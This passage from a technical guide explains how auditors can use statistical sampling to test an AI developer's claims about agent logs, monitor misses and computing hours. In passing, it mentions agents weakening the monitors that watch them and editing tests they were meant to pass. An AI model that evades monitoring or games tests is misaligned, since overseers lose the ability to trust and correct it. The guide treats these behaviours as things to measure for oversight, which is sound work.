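A random number generator picks the jobs. The assurer can draw the job numbers before the quarter ends by estimating how many jobs there will be. In the guide's example, a company has issued 10,000 invoices in ten months and expects 2,500 more, so the auditor draws numbers between 1 and 12,500 and examines the later invoices once they exist. It is safer to estimate too high, because the auditor can replace a number that no invoice ends up having but can't select an invoice numbered above the range. An assurer who used this method for computing jobs would have to keep the drawn numbers secret from the developer.

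If a selected job was cancelled before it started, the rule never applied to it, so the auditor replaces it with the job matching the next random number. A job whose approval record is missing usually stays in the sample, because the PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count an item they cannot examine as a deviation.

Software that estimates rates from large collections may make the opposite assumption. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records match a description and treats dropped records as missing at random, in effect assuming they resemble the rest. This is reasonable for a search tool, but in an audit it would let a developer lower its estimated error rate by losing its worst records.

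The assurer may stop once the deviations exceed the number allowed, because the remaining items cannot change the result. But GAO/CIGIE points out that completing the sample gives an estimate of the true deviation rate and helps the auditor judge how serious the weakness is.

### Evaluating the result

The deviation rate in the sample is the best single estimate of the rate among all the jobs. The conclusion depends on the upper limit, the highest true rate that is still consistent with the sample. At 95 percent confidence, this is the rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of finding as few deviations as the assurer found. For a clean sample, the upper limit p follows from reversing the earlier formula:

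p = 1 - risk^(1/n)

One deviation in 60 takes an extra term, because any of the 60 items could have been the one that failed:

(1 - p)^60 + 60 × p × (1 - p)^59 = 0.05

A computer or a printed table supplies the solution. The limits for a sample of 60 are:

| Deviations found | Rate in the sample | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.2% |

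The assurer can quickly approximate the upper limit on the deviation rate by dividing 3.00 by the sample size if the sample has no deviations, 4.75 if it has one, or 6.30 if it has two. For 60 items, this gives 5.0, 7.9 and 10.5 percent. Each figure slightly overstates the limit, which is the safe direction.

In the PCAOB's example, two or more deviations in a sample of 60 may be too many for a tolerable rate of 5 percent. The example does not cover exactly one deviation, but one is also too many at 95 percent confidence, because the upper limit is then 7.7 percent. The sample would still support the weaker claim that fewer than 8 percent of the jobs lacked approval.

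### Why 20 million sessions need hardly more checks than 20,000

These formulas don't use the number of jobs, 8,000, because the chance of drawing an error depends on the share of errors, and removing a few items barely changes that share. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 sessions are mislabeled. The first draw has a 5 percent chance of finding one, and after 58 correctly labeled sessions the chance is still only 5.01 percent. In a log of 20 million sessions with the same share of errors, it hardly rises at all. The chance that 59 random sessions are all correctly labeled is 4.83 percent in the smaller log and 4.85 percent in the larger one, so both need a sample of 59 to bring that chance below 5 percent.

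Population size matters when the sample is a large share of the population. According to the AICPA, a plan that needs 93 items from a large population also needs 93 from a population of 5,000, but only 90 from 1,000 and 64 from 100. The same effect appears at very low tolerable rates. Confirming a rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 sessions from a log of 20 million but about 2,780 from a log of 20,000.

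This result is easy to misapply, because a sample limits the rate of errors rather than their number. After a clean sample of 59, there could still be about 1,000 wrong labels among 20,000 sessions, or about 1 million among 20 million. To rule out more than 1,000 errors, the assurer has to increase the sample in proportion to the log, from 59 checks for the smaller log to about 60,000 for the larger one.

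A larger log also tends to contain more groups that differ from one another. If the assurer wants a separate conclusion for each of 50 research teams, it must check 59 sessions from each team, or 2,950 in total. A single sample of 59 has a 55 percent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 percent of the log, such as the users of an experimental agent.

These sample sizes also assume that the items are independent. An assurer who reads 20 actions from each session, with the within-session correlation of 0.3 used earlier, should multiply the sample sizes by the design effect of 6.7. A plan for 59 actions would then need about 400.

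### Choosing the tolerable rate

The AICPA gives illustrative tolerable rates of 2 to 7 percent for substantial reliance on a control, 6 to 12 percent for moderate reliance and 11 to 20 percent for little reliance. A missing approval does not mean that anything else was wrong with the job, so these rates are less generous than they can seem. A 5 percent rate would mean that 400 of the 8,000 jobs lacked approval, but an employee would probably have approved most of them if asked.

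A safety claim often lacks this cushion because the deviation may itself be the harm. Zhang found severe monitor evasion, in which agents weaken the systems meant to watch them, in 1.9 percent of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding-agent transcripts. With a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the 181-item plan would pass a log with that much evasion about three times in four. The pass would be correct because the rate is below the limit, but a log of 20 million sessions would contain 380,000 with severe evasion.

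For safety claims, it makes more sense to set the tolerable rate by dividing the largest number of cases the assurer could accept by the number of items. Suppose the developer says its agents disabled monitoring in fewer than 200 of 20 million sessions. The tolerable rate is then 0.001 percent, and a sample with no such cases would have to contain about 300,000 sessions to support the claim. Reading them at 30 minutes each would take 150,000 hours.

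The assurer can tell from this calculation, before reading any sessions, that sampling the whole log is the wrong test. A better test might sample only the sessions that had the technical ability to disable monitoring. If the developer's access records show that there were only 40,000 of these, 200 cases would be 0.5 percent of them, and reading about 600 sessions would be enough. The conclusion would then also depend on the access records being right.

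### Looking for rare events

Auditors call a plan that expects no deviations "discovery sampling." The AICPA treats it as essentially the same method as the one above. The name fits because the formula also gives the sample size needed for a good chance of seeing at least one rare, serious event.

In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked one in every 47,000 actions by the company's agents. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one event that rare, an assurer would have to examine about 141,000 randomly chosen actions. At two minutes per action, that would take 4,700 hours, or more than two years of work for one person. The monitor already counts the actions it blocks, so the calculation matters only for similarly rare events that no software has counted.

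A single observed event would also give only a rough estimate of the rate. With one event in 141,000 actions, the true rate could be from about one in 30,000 to one in 2.7 million, allowing a 5 percent risk of error at each end. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take around 96 events, or about 4.5 million actions if the true rate is one in 47,000.

It is easy to conclude too much from a sample that contains no events. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes a process with a known success rate of exactly 1 in 70 that failed in all 256 independent trials, which had about a 2.5 percent chance of happening. The bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing results from the sample, gave an interval of zero width because redrawing from 256 failures can only produce more failures. The auditor's formula at 95 percent confidence would have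 given an upper limit of 1.2 percent, which is much closer to the true rate of 1.4 percent but still too low. A limit set at 95 percent confidence can fall below the true rate in up to 5 percent of samples.

*SignalCount* uses the same formula for empty samples at 90 percent confidence, where the upper limit is about 2.303 / n. An empty sample of 1,000 would give an upper limit of 0.23 percent, but the service never reports one below 1 percent. This minimum makes it unsuitable for confirming very low rates, since 1 percent of 20 million sessions is 200,000.

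All of these methods require the assurer to know what to look for. The Good-Turing estimate instead gives the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure that has not appeared before. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions read, because many one-off failures suggest that many other types are still unseen. If 12 types each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 0.4 percent.

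*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper limit on this chance. It tests the method in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each with 3,000 random draws from 4,961 SWE-chat sessions. The failure types in those sessions were already on record, so the true chance was known at every step. The limit stays valid however often the examiner recalculates it, so the examiner could stop reading once it was low enough, without the penalty that comes from enlarging an ordinary sample.

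### Cases that a monitor missed

A developer will usually have software that searches for rare events, and the assurer needs to know how many it missed. Suppose a monitor flags 20,000 of the 20 million sessions in the invented log, or one in 1,000, and leaves the other 19.98 million unflagged. That rate is realistic, since IT之家 reports that one to two in every thousand agent activities at Anthropic are marked for further review.

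The assurer reads 3,000 random unflagged sessions and finds no missed cases. The upper limit on the rate of missed cases is therefore 3 / 3,000, or 0.1 percent, which is about 20,000 of the 19.98 million unflagged sessions. Even if every flagged session is a genuine case, the monitor may have missed as many cases as it caught.

| Unflagged sessions read without finding a case | Missed cases still possible at 95% confidence |
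|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 1,000 |
| 600,000 | 100 |

Lowering the limit to 1,000 cases takes about 60,000 readings, or 30,000 hours at half an hour each. These limits also assume that readers recognise every case they read. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit after 3,000 readings that find no cases rises from 20,000 to 25,000.

### Sampling more heavily where the monitor's score is high

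Monitors often give each session a score, and sessions just below the threshold for a flag are more likely to contain missed cases than those near zero. The assurer can sample the higher-scoring sessions more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the total. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that this helps because plain random sampling, though right on average, gives estimates that vary widely when defects are rare. Drawing only defective items would be ideal, but nobody knows which items are defective before examining them, so the assurer uses the score as a guide.

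Suppose 480,000 of the unflagged sessions have middling scores and the other 19.5 million have low ones. The assurer reads 1,500 from each group and finds 15 missed cases in the middling group and none in the low group. Each middling session in the sample represents 320 sessions (480,000 / 1,500), so the middling group contains an estimated 4,800 missed cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2,700 to 7,900. If those 4,800 were the only missed cases, a simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 49 percent chance of finding none.

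The drawback is that the assurer read only 1,500 low-scoring sessions, each representing 13,000 others. Even if none of those 1,500 was a missed case, there could still be as many as about 39,000 missed cases among the low-scoring sessions, compared with 20,000 in the whole unflagged group after 3,000 clean random readings. Sampling the highest-scoring unflagged sessions more heavily is better for showing that a monitor misses things, but an assurer who hopes to show that it misses very little must mostly read the sessions it scored as least suspicious, because there are so many of them.

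The estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every session has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Poor scores do waste effort and widen the range around the estimate. Dividing the log into score groups and reading a minimum number of sessions from each limits both problems, which is why *Label-Efficient Monitoring* combines such groups with heavier sampling inside them.

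*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a related technique, importance sampling, to estimate how likely an agentic model is to produce a rare output from one fixed input. Importance sampling means oversampling the cases likely to show the event and then correcting for the oversampling. The technique could help test a developer's claim that a model would almost never take a certain action in a given situation. It cannot measure how many times agents took that action last quarter, because that also depends on which situations they encountered.

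### Why the top-ranked cases cannot give a rate

Reviewing only the highest-scoring records breaks the requirement that every record have some chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for this. Of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's second monitor flags each week, human reviewers see about the top 50. If all 50 contained serious misconduct, the total among the flagged transcripts could be anywhere from 50 to about 100,000. If none did, a poor ranking might still have placed serious cases further down.

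The usual measure of a good ranking has the same limitation. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a way to find misbehaviour in agent logs, scores a review order by how many actions a person would examine before reaching the first confirmed case, such as an agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass. This is a sensible measure for a search tool, but a log whose only case is in tenth place gets the same score as one with its first case in tenth place and 10,000 more below it.

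An assurer can keep the benefits of ranked review by adding a random sample of the rest. Suppose reviewers read the top 50 transcripts and 300 chosen at random from the other 99,950. If six of the 300 contain serious misconduct, the estimate for those 99,950 is about 2,000 cases, with a range of roughly 700 to 4,300. The assurer would then add the number of cases found in the top 50, which is exact because reviewers read them all.

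## How can a sample test a reported total of computing use?

The fictional developer reports that its agents used 12 million accelerator-hours on AI research and development in the quarter. An assurer can test this total with monetary-unit sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded amount. Auditors developed the method for money, but it works equally well for chip time. If 60 sampled items contain no errors, the assurer can be 95 percent confident that the developer has not overstated the total by more than 5 percent. To test for understatement, the assurer needs a separate sample, drawn from the hours that the developer recorded under other labels.

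### Origins of the method

At the start of the twentieth century, many auditors still examined every transaction. The AICPA recounts that auditors turned to selected tests as American companies grew, but chose the number of items by judgment. A 1955 study collected several accountants' plans for the same audit and found no clear pattern in how much each would test. In 1962, an AICPA committee concluded that the profession's standards permitted statistical sampling.

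Ordinary survey methods worked poorly for accounts because they give every item the same chance of selection, and a few items often hold most of the money. Computing jobs present the same problem. Suppose 40 of the fictional developer's 8,000 large jobs accounted for half the hours used by all 8,000. A random sample of 60 jobs would have a 74 percent chance of including none of the 40.

In 1961 the Dutch auditor van Heerden proposed sampling individual guilders instead of whole invoices. Kenneth Stringer, of the American firm Haskins & Sells, described a similar approach in 1963 and showed how to calculate an upper limit on the total error when some items are only partly wrong. Anderson and Teitlebaum popularised the method in Canada in the 1970s as "dollar-unit sampling". The AICPA calls it probability-proportional-to-size sampling.

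### Selecting accelerator-hours

The assurer first sets the tolerable misstatement, here 600,000 hours. An overstatement of that size would mean that research used 28.5 percent of the developer's computing and not the reported 30 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the sample size follows from the factor of 3.00 for a sample with no errors:

n = 3.00 × 12,000,000 / 600,000 = 60

Dividing 12 million by 60 gives a sampling interval of 200,000 hours. The assurer then lists the jobs and keeps a running total of their recorded hours. A random number between 1 and 200,000 picks the first hour, and the assurer takes every 200,000th hour after it. With a random start of 130,000, the top of the list might look like this:

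| Job | Recorded hours | Running total | Selected hour in this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72,000 | 72,000 | None |
| B | 90,000 | 162,000 | 130,000 |
| C | 40 | 162,040 | None |
| D | 310,000 | 472,040 | 330,000 |
| E | 64,000 | 536,040 | 530,000 |

The assurer examines jobs B, D and E. Job B had a 45 percent chance of selection (90,000 / 200,000), and job C had a 1 in 5,000 chance. Job D was certain to be selected because it is longer than the interval.

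The assurer therefore examines every job of 200,000 hours or more, and sampling risk applies only to the rest. This fits the PCAOB's advice to examine any item whose error could by itself reach the tolerable misstatement. It can also make the sample much smaller. If 20 training runs accounted for 10 million of the 12 million hours, the remaining 2 million would contain only 10 selected hours, and the assurer would examine 30 jobs in all.

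An auditor who has examined a few large items that make up most of a total may still need to sample the rest. The AICPA gives the example of a company that bought $2 million of fixed assets, with $1.6 million in five purchases and $400,000 in 400 smaller ones. After examining the five, the auditor decides whether to sample the 400 by considering the risk of a material error in the $400,000, which is unaffected by the 80 percent already examined.

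For each selected job, the assurer compares the recorded hours with other evidence, such as the cluster's record of when the job started and stopped and how many chips it held. The assurer also reads enough of the session that launched the job to see whether the work was research. The result is a taint, the error as a fraction of the recorded amount:

taint = (recorded hours - correct hours) / recorded hours

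If the log counted part of job B twice and the correct figure is 45,000 hours, job B's taint is 0.5. If job E crashed and the log recorded another 12,800 hours for it afterwards, its taint is 0.2. A customer-support job labelled as research has a taint of 1, even if the log recorded its hours correctly.

When the evidence for a job is missing, the PCAOB's rules for tests of amounts let the auditor leave the job unexamined if treating it as misstated would not change the conclusion. Otherwise the auditor has to look for other evidence. In a sample of 60 with a 5 percent limit, a single job with a taint of 1 changes the conclusion, so the assurer would have to look for other evidence, such as the power records of the machines that ran the job.

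### From taints to an upper limit

Each selected hour represents the 200,000 hours in its interval, so the assurer projects an error by multiplying the taint by the interval. The projected error is 100,000 hours for job B and 40,000 for job E. If the other jobs are correct, the projected errors add up to 140,000 hours, or 1.2 percent of the reported total.

Errors in the largest jobs need no projection because the assurer has examined all of those jobs. If job D had been overstated by 31,000 hours, the assurer would add exactly 31,000 hours. The example assumes that the largest jobs were correct.

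The projected error is the best estimate, but the true error could be much larger. Stringer's method calculates an upper limit from the factors used for yes-or-no tests, which at 95 percent confidence are 3.00 for no errors, 4.75 for one and 6.30 for two. The first error therefore adds 1.75 to the factor, and the second adds 1.55. Stringer multiplied each addition by a taint, starting with the largest:

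upper limit = 200,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.5 + 1.55 × 0.2) = 837,000

The 3.00 allows for errors that the sample missed, on the cautious assumption that every missed error is total. It contributes 600,000 of the 837,000 hours. The rest reflects the two errors that the assurer found. (Using exact binomial limits in place of these factors gives about 811,000.)

The upper limit is above 600,000, so the test fails. With mistakes in two of them, the 60 sampled jobs are too few to rule out a material error. The developer's total is not necessarily materially wrong, since the best estimate of the error is less than a quarter of the tolerable amount.

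With a plan for 60 items, a single error makes the sample fail, because even a sample with no errors has an upper limit of exactly 600,000 hours, the most the assurer can tolerate. Suppose 1 hour in 30 belonged to an overstated job, and the average taint of those jobs was 0.35. The assurer could easily tolerate the true overstatement of 140,000 hours, but a sample of 60 would still fail about 87 percent of the time.

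A larger sample helps by shortening the interval. With 150 items, the interval is 80,000 hours. The same two taints then give a projected error of 56,000 hours and an upper limit of about 335,000, so the test passes comfortably.

A sample of 150 from the same log would probably contain more errors. At the same error rate, the assurer might find five taints of 0.5, 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.2, which again project to 140,000 hours. The upper limit would then be about 457,000 hours, so the test would still pass.

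### Testing for hours that the developer left out

Monetary-unit sampling is good at finding overstatements but poor at finding understatements, because a record's chance of selection rises with its recorded size. A job that used 150,000 hours but is logged as 1,000 has a 1 in 200 chance of selection. If the developer labelled the job as customer support, it has no chance, because its hours are not in the 12 million from which the sample is drawn.

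Understatement also poses a mathematical problem, because its taint has no upper limit. A taint for overstatement cannot exceed 1, since a job cannot have used fewer than zero hours, but the job recorded as 1,000 hours is short by 149 times its recorded amount. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, explain that a sample alone supports no useful conclusion about an average unless something limits the possible values. A tiny share of extreme values can change the average while leaving almost every sample unaffected.

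Zhu and Duchi show that knowing values cannot be negative is enough to set a lower limit on their average, and they mention computing costs as one application. A test for overstatement needs a lower limit on the ratio of correct to recorded hours. This lower limit cannot set an upper limit on the hours the developer actually used.

Where a developer gains by reporting too little, the assurer must also sample the 28 million hours under other labels. The same tolerable misstatement gives:

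n = 3.00 × 28,000,000 / 600,000 = 140

The interval is again 200,000 hours. The taint is now the fraction of a job's recorded hours spent on AI research, which lies between 0 and 1 if the log recorded the job's total hours correctly. If none of the 140 items contains any research, the assurer can be 95 percent confident that no more than 600,000 research hours are hidden under other labels. This bound does not cover hours missing from the log.

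If one of the 140 jobs turned out to be entirely research, the upper limit would rise to 950,000 hours (4.75 × 200,000). A plan that allowed for one such job would need 222 items.

Splitting hidden work into smaller jobs would not help the developer much. Suppose it hid 150,000 research hours and the assurer drew 140 hours at random from the 28 million. The chance that at least one falls in the hidden work is 53 percent, whether that work was one job or a thousand. For 600,000 hidden hours, the chance is 95 percent.

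The two clean samples, 200 items in all, would put the true research total between 11.4 million and 12.6 million hours. Each sample has a 5 percent risk of error, so confidence in the range is at least 90 percent.

Developers are probably more tempted to overstate than understate a figure like Anthropic's share of computing that goes to safety work. If the fictional developer reported 6 percent of its research computing as safety work, the total would be 720,000 hours. Ruling out an overstatement of 5 percent of that total, or 36,000 hours, would again take 60 items, because the sample size depends on the tolerable misstatement as a fraction of the total.

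### Other ways to estimate the error

*Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020) lists three older alternatives. Difference estimation finds the average difference between recorded and correct amounts in the sample and applies it to every item. Ratio estimation multiplies the recorded total by the ratio of correct to recorded amounts in the sample. Mean-per-unit estimation multiplies the sample's average correct amount by the number of items, so its estimate is very unstable when a few jobs are thousands of times larger than the rest.

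Ratio estimation works well when small errors affect almost every item. Suppose a faulty meter makes 3 percent of every job's recorded hours false. All 60 taints are 0.03, and ratio estimation puts the error at 360,000 hours with hardly any uncertainty. The Stringer limit is about 1.03 million hours because it still allows for rare jobs that are entirely wrong. An assurer who found 60 identical taints would do better to correct the meter readings first and then test what remained.

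The usual margins of error for these older methods rely on the normal distribution, which makes them unreliable when most items have no error. If 1 percent of the hours came from jobs that were entirely mislabelled, 55 percent of random samples of 60 hours would contain none of them. For those samples, the normal approximation would give an upper limit of zero, although the true overstatement would be 120,000 hours. For the sample with taints of 0.5 and 0.2, it gives an upper limit of 316,000 hours and would pass a total that Stringer's method fails.

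Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, measured how often the standard normal interval contains the true average for data with three possible values. The interval was meant to do so 95 percent of the time. In the worst cases, it did so only 6 percent of the time with five observations and 31 percent with 30.

### What has been proved

Stringer's bound has a good record in practice, but nobody appears to have proved that it achieves its stated confidence. *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 1996) described it as widely used, rather conservative and without a rigorous proof. The statistician Peter Bickel had partly supported the claim that it is conservative in a 1992 work. *Facts, phantasies, and a new proposal concerning the stringer bound* (de Jager, Pap and van Zuijlen, 1997) noted that no counterexample was available until 1994.

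*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) reports that the bound fails for some distributions at confidence levels below 50 percent, which no auditor would use. In 2021 it was still unknown whether the bound holds at higher levels, and the question seems to remain open in December 2026.

The same paper discussed a lesser-known bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005, which gave tight limits but also lacked a proof. In July 2026, *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proved Gaffke's conjecture for every sample size, provided that the observations are independent and cannot fall below zero.

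To calculate Gaffke's upper limit, the auditor first adds one imaginary item with a taint of 1 to the sample. A computer then repeatedly gives the 61 items random weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely, and calculates the weighted average taint each time. The upper limit is the value that 95 percent of these averages fall below. It equals the exact limit for a yes-or-no test when the sample has no errors, and it is 6.3 percent, or 756,000 hours, when there are two errors with taints of 0.5 and 0.2.

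The next table compares four upper limits for samples with those two taints. Hoeffding's bound, the third method, adds √(ln(1/risk) / 2n) to the average taint. Like Gaffke's bound, it treats the 60 or 150 selected hours as independent random draws.

| Method | Upper limit from 60 items | Upper limit from 150 items | Guarantee at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 316,000 | 127,000 | Fails for some populations |
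| Stringer | 837,000 | 335,000 | No known proof |
| Hoeffding | 2,036,000 | 1,255,000 | Proved |
| Gaffke | 756,000 | 308,000 | Proved |

Before 2026, an assurer who wanted a proof had to accept a much wider limit or use a newer betting method, which calculates limits from imaginary wagers. In Abraham's comparison on samples of up to 30, Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those that kept their stated confidence, and it was 17 to 20 percent shorter than a leading betting interval. Free software calculates Gaffke's interval in less than a millisecond.

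In *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) also found that Gaffke's interval was the shortest in their simulations, and proved that it becomes as narrow as the normal interval in large samples. They showed that Gaffke's test can be improved in some special cases, but this has not produced a generally useful shorter interval. In *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) proved that no valid bound that ranks possible samples in the same order as Gaffke's can beat it.

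Stringer's bound might also be repairable. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, show how to turn any ranking of samples into a valid bound, even if the ranking comes from an unproved formula. An assurer could in principle apply their method to Stringer's ranking. However, the method can take a lot of computation, and Gaffke's bound is already available.

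For a contested figure about AI agents, Gaffke's bound looks like the better choice. The proof requires independent draws, so the assurer would have to change the selection method slightly, choosing 60 random hours from the whole total instead of taking every 200,000th hour from one random start. Stringer's bound is still useful for planning because anyone can work it out by hand.

### Why an assurer cannot add items until the test passes

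If the assurer keeps adding jobs to the failed sample of 60 until the upper limit drops below 600,000, each extension raises the chance of accepting a bad total, as in the test of job approvals.

Suppose the developer has overstated the total by exactly 600,000 hours, all in jobs that were not research. Five percent of the hours are then wrong. An assurer who extends the sample after each failure, using the standard sizes for a yes-or-no test, runs these risks:

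| Sample size | Errors allowed | Chance that the bad total has passed by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Each sample size would be valid on its own, but five attempts more than double the risk of accepting a bad total. With no limit on attempts, the bad total would eventually pass. Gaffke's bound has the same weakness. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) notes that the proof of the bound does not cover a sample whose size depends on the results.

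### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a new range for the true value after each sampled item. At 95 percent confidence, there is at most a 5 percent chance that at least one of these ranges misses the true value, so the assurer can stop whenever the range is good enough.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against the claim under test. Suppose the assurer wants to reject the claim that the overstatement is at least 5 percent. The assurer starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and draws random hours from the total. After each one, the assurer multiplies the capital by

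(1 - taint) / 0.95

A correct item raises the capital by about 5.3 percent, while an item with a taint of 0.5 nearly halves it. If the overstatement is exactly 5 percent, the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. If it is larger, the assurer loses money on average.

Under Ville's inequality, a player who starts such a game with a capital of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the game lasts. An assurer whose capital reaches 20 can therefore reject the claim with at most a 5 percent risk of error, even after checking the capital at every step.

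After the first 60 items, two of which have taints of 0.5 and 0.2, the capital is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.95^60, or about 8.7. The test has not passed, but the assurer can keep sampling. If the next 17 items are correct, the capital reaches 20.8 at item 77, and the assurer can stop and accept the total.

Repeating the game for every possible overstatement, not just 5 percent, gives the whole confidence sequence, which consists of all the values against which the capital is still below 20. After the first 60 items, its upper limit is about 757,000 hours, almost identical to Gaffke's.

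In this version of the game, the assurer stakes as much as the rules permit, and one entirely wrong item permanently reduces the capital to zero. A more careful assurer could stake half as much. A correct item would then raise the capital by only 2.6 percent, but an entirely wrong one would only halve it. A clean sample would need 116 items to pass, and a sample with one entirely wrong item would need 144, compared with 59 and 93 under the fixed-size plans. Better betting strategies adjust the stake as results come in, which reduces the number of extra items needed.

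The assurer must choose each stake before seeing the next item, but may base the choice on everything already examined. Zhu and Duchi note that betting methods remain valid in this more flexible setting.

### Lessons from election audits

Election officials already use this kind of test. In a risk-limiting audit, they check randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

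*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) shows how to run such an audit with a confidence sequence. In a contest that Alice reportedly won against Bob, each vote for Alice counts as 1, each vote for Bob as 0 and each invalid ballot as 1/2. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above 1/2. The officials draw ballots at random and may stop once the lower end of the confidence sequence is above 1/2. They can also continue for extra assurance, or switch to a full count at any time, without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result.

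Most risk-limiting audit methods since about 2009 have used tests that remain valid at every sample size, but the earliest did not. Some of the early work borrowed from financial auditing. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an audit with a 25 percent risk limit that selected batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain, calculated taints for them, and evaluated them with a relative of the multinomial bound that accountants use.

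If an election audit never finds strong enough evidence, a full count settles the result, but agent logs are too numerous to check in full. An assurer could examine all 8,000 of the fictional developer's large jobs in about 4,000 hours, at half an hour each, but could not read the sessions behind millions of small ones. The engagement plan should therefore set a maximum sample size. If the evidence is still too weak at that point, the assurer stops and reports that it does not support the total.

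### Risk-limiting financial audits

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, brought the election methods back to accounting to estimate the misstated fraction of a total. The audit continues until the confidence sequence is narrower than a width chosen in advance. For the 12 million research hours, a width of 0.05 would narrow the overstatement to a range of 600,000 hours.

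If the developer had overstated its computing use by 1 million hours, the usual test would only fail the total. A risk-limiting financial audit could estimate the size of the error, reporting that the overstatement was between, say, 800,000 and 1.4 million hours, which would be more useful to anyone deciding what to do about it.

The method starts with the taint f(i) of each transaction and its share π(i) of the recorded total. The misstated fraction m* is the sum of π(i) × f(i) over all transactions. For every possible value m, the auditor plays a separate betting game, in which the capital after transaction t is

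W_t(m) = W_{t-1}(m) × (1 + λ_t × (Z_t - μ_t(m)))

Here λ_t is the stake, and Z_t is the error found in the transaction, as a share of the recorded total, divided by the transaction's chance of selection. μ_t(m) is the error that would remain among the unexamined transactions if m were the true fraction. The game is fair if m is correct, because Z_t then equals μ_t(m) on average, but a good betting strategy makes the capital grow if m is wrong. For 95 percent confidence, the auditor discards every m for which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the range.

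The main selection rule draws transactions in proportion to their recorded amounts, as monetary-unit sampling does. But it never draws the same transaction twice, so the auditor doesn't spend time re-examining a job.

Shekhar and colleagues also use limits that need no statistics. The total error must be at least the error already found, and at most that error plus everything not yet examined. If an assurer has examined jobs covering 11.5 million of the 12 million hours and found them overstated by 50,000 hours, the total overstatement must be between 50,000 and 550,000 hours. These limits help most when a few large jobs dominate the total. An assurer who wanted complete certainty would rely on these limits alone, examining the largest jobs first until the rest added up to too little to matter.

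Tests of the method used simulated transactions, with the large ones averaging 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. In some simulations, the large transactions had taints of 0.4 to 0.5 and the small ones had taints of 0.001 to 0.01. Other simulations swapped these ranges. Each main comparison used 500 runs, with 95 percent confidence and a target width of 0.05.

Selection in proportion to size gave narrower ranges than equal-chance selection in all four settings. The advantage was greatest when only a few transactions were large. Equal-chance selection without the certain limits had to examine every transaction. The paper also uses predictions from an AI model to reduce the sample further.

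These results support using the method on populations like a computing log, where a few jobs use most of the hours, but they come from invented data, which cannot show how the method would perform on real errors. The method also assumes that every taint is between 0 and 1, so, like monetary-unit sampling, it does not detect jobs recorded at far too few hours. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers funded the research and discussed the work with the authors.

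Spertus, Sridhar and Stark later extended the approach to populations divided into groups (*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, 2024). Their tests, which they applied to election audits, let an auditor stop sampling at any point in each group while controlling the overall risk. For each combination of group averages that would make the overall claim false, the method runs a betting game in every group and multiplies the results.

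*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies confidence sequences to mislabelled records. An expert checks records drawn at random from chosen groups, and some kinds of mislabelling count for more than others. An assurer might use a similar design to examine research jobs and other jobs in the same audit, shifting effort to whichever group has more misplaced hours.

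## How can a sample test the way work was classified?

Many figures about AI agents depend on how the developer classified the work, such as whether a session was AI research, whether a research project served safety or capabilities (making models more powerful), or how far AI led a task. An assurer can test this by having people reclassify a sample of the records, then correcting the reported share for the mistakes they find. The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on a reference label (the classification the assurer treats as correct), and experts often disagree about what that label should be.

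### Errors in both directions

Wrongly labelling a session as research raises the measured research share, while giving a research session another label lowers it. These errors partly cancel, and auditors can estimate the net error by sampling sessions with and without the research label.

Suppose the assurer reads 400 sessions from each group:

| Developer's label | Sessions | Wrong labels among 400 checked | Estimated wrong labels in the group |
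|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | 6 million | 20 (5%) | 300,000 |
| Everything else | 14 million | 12 (3%) | 420,000 |

The corrected number of research sessions is 6 million - 300,000 + 420,000, or 6.12 million. That is 30.6 percent of the log. The margin of error combines the uncertainty in the two error rates, each weighted by its group's share of the log:

1.96 × √(0.3² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 400 + 0.7² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) = 1.3 percentage points

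The true share is therefore probably between 29.3 and 31.9 percent, and the reported 30 percent passes easily.

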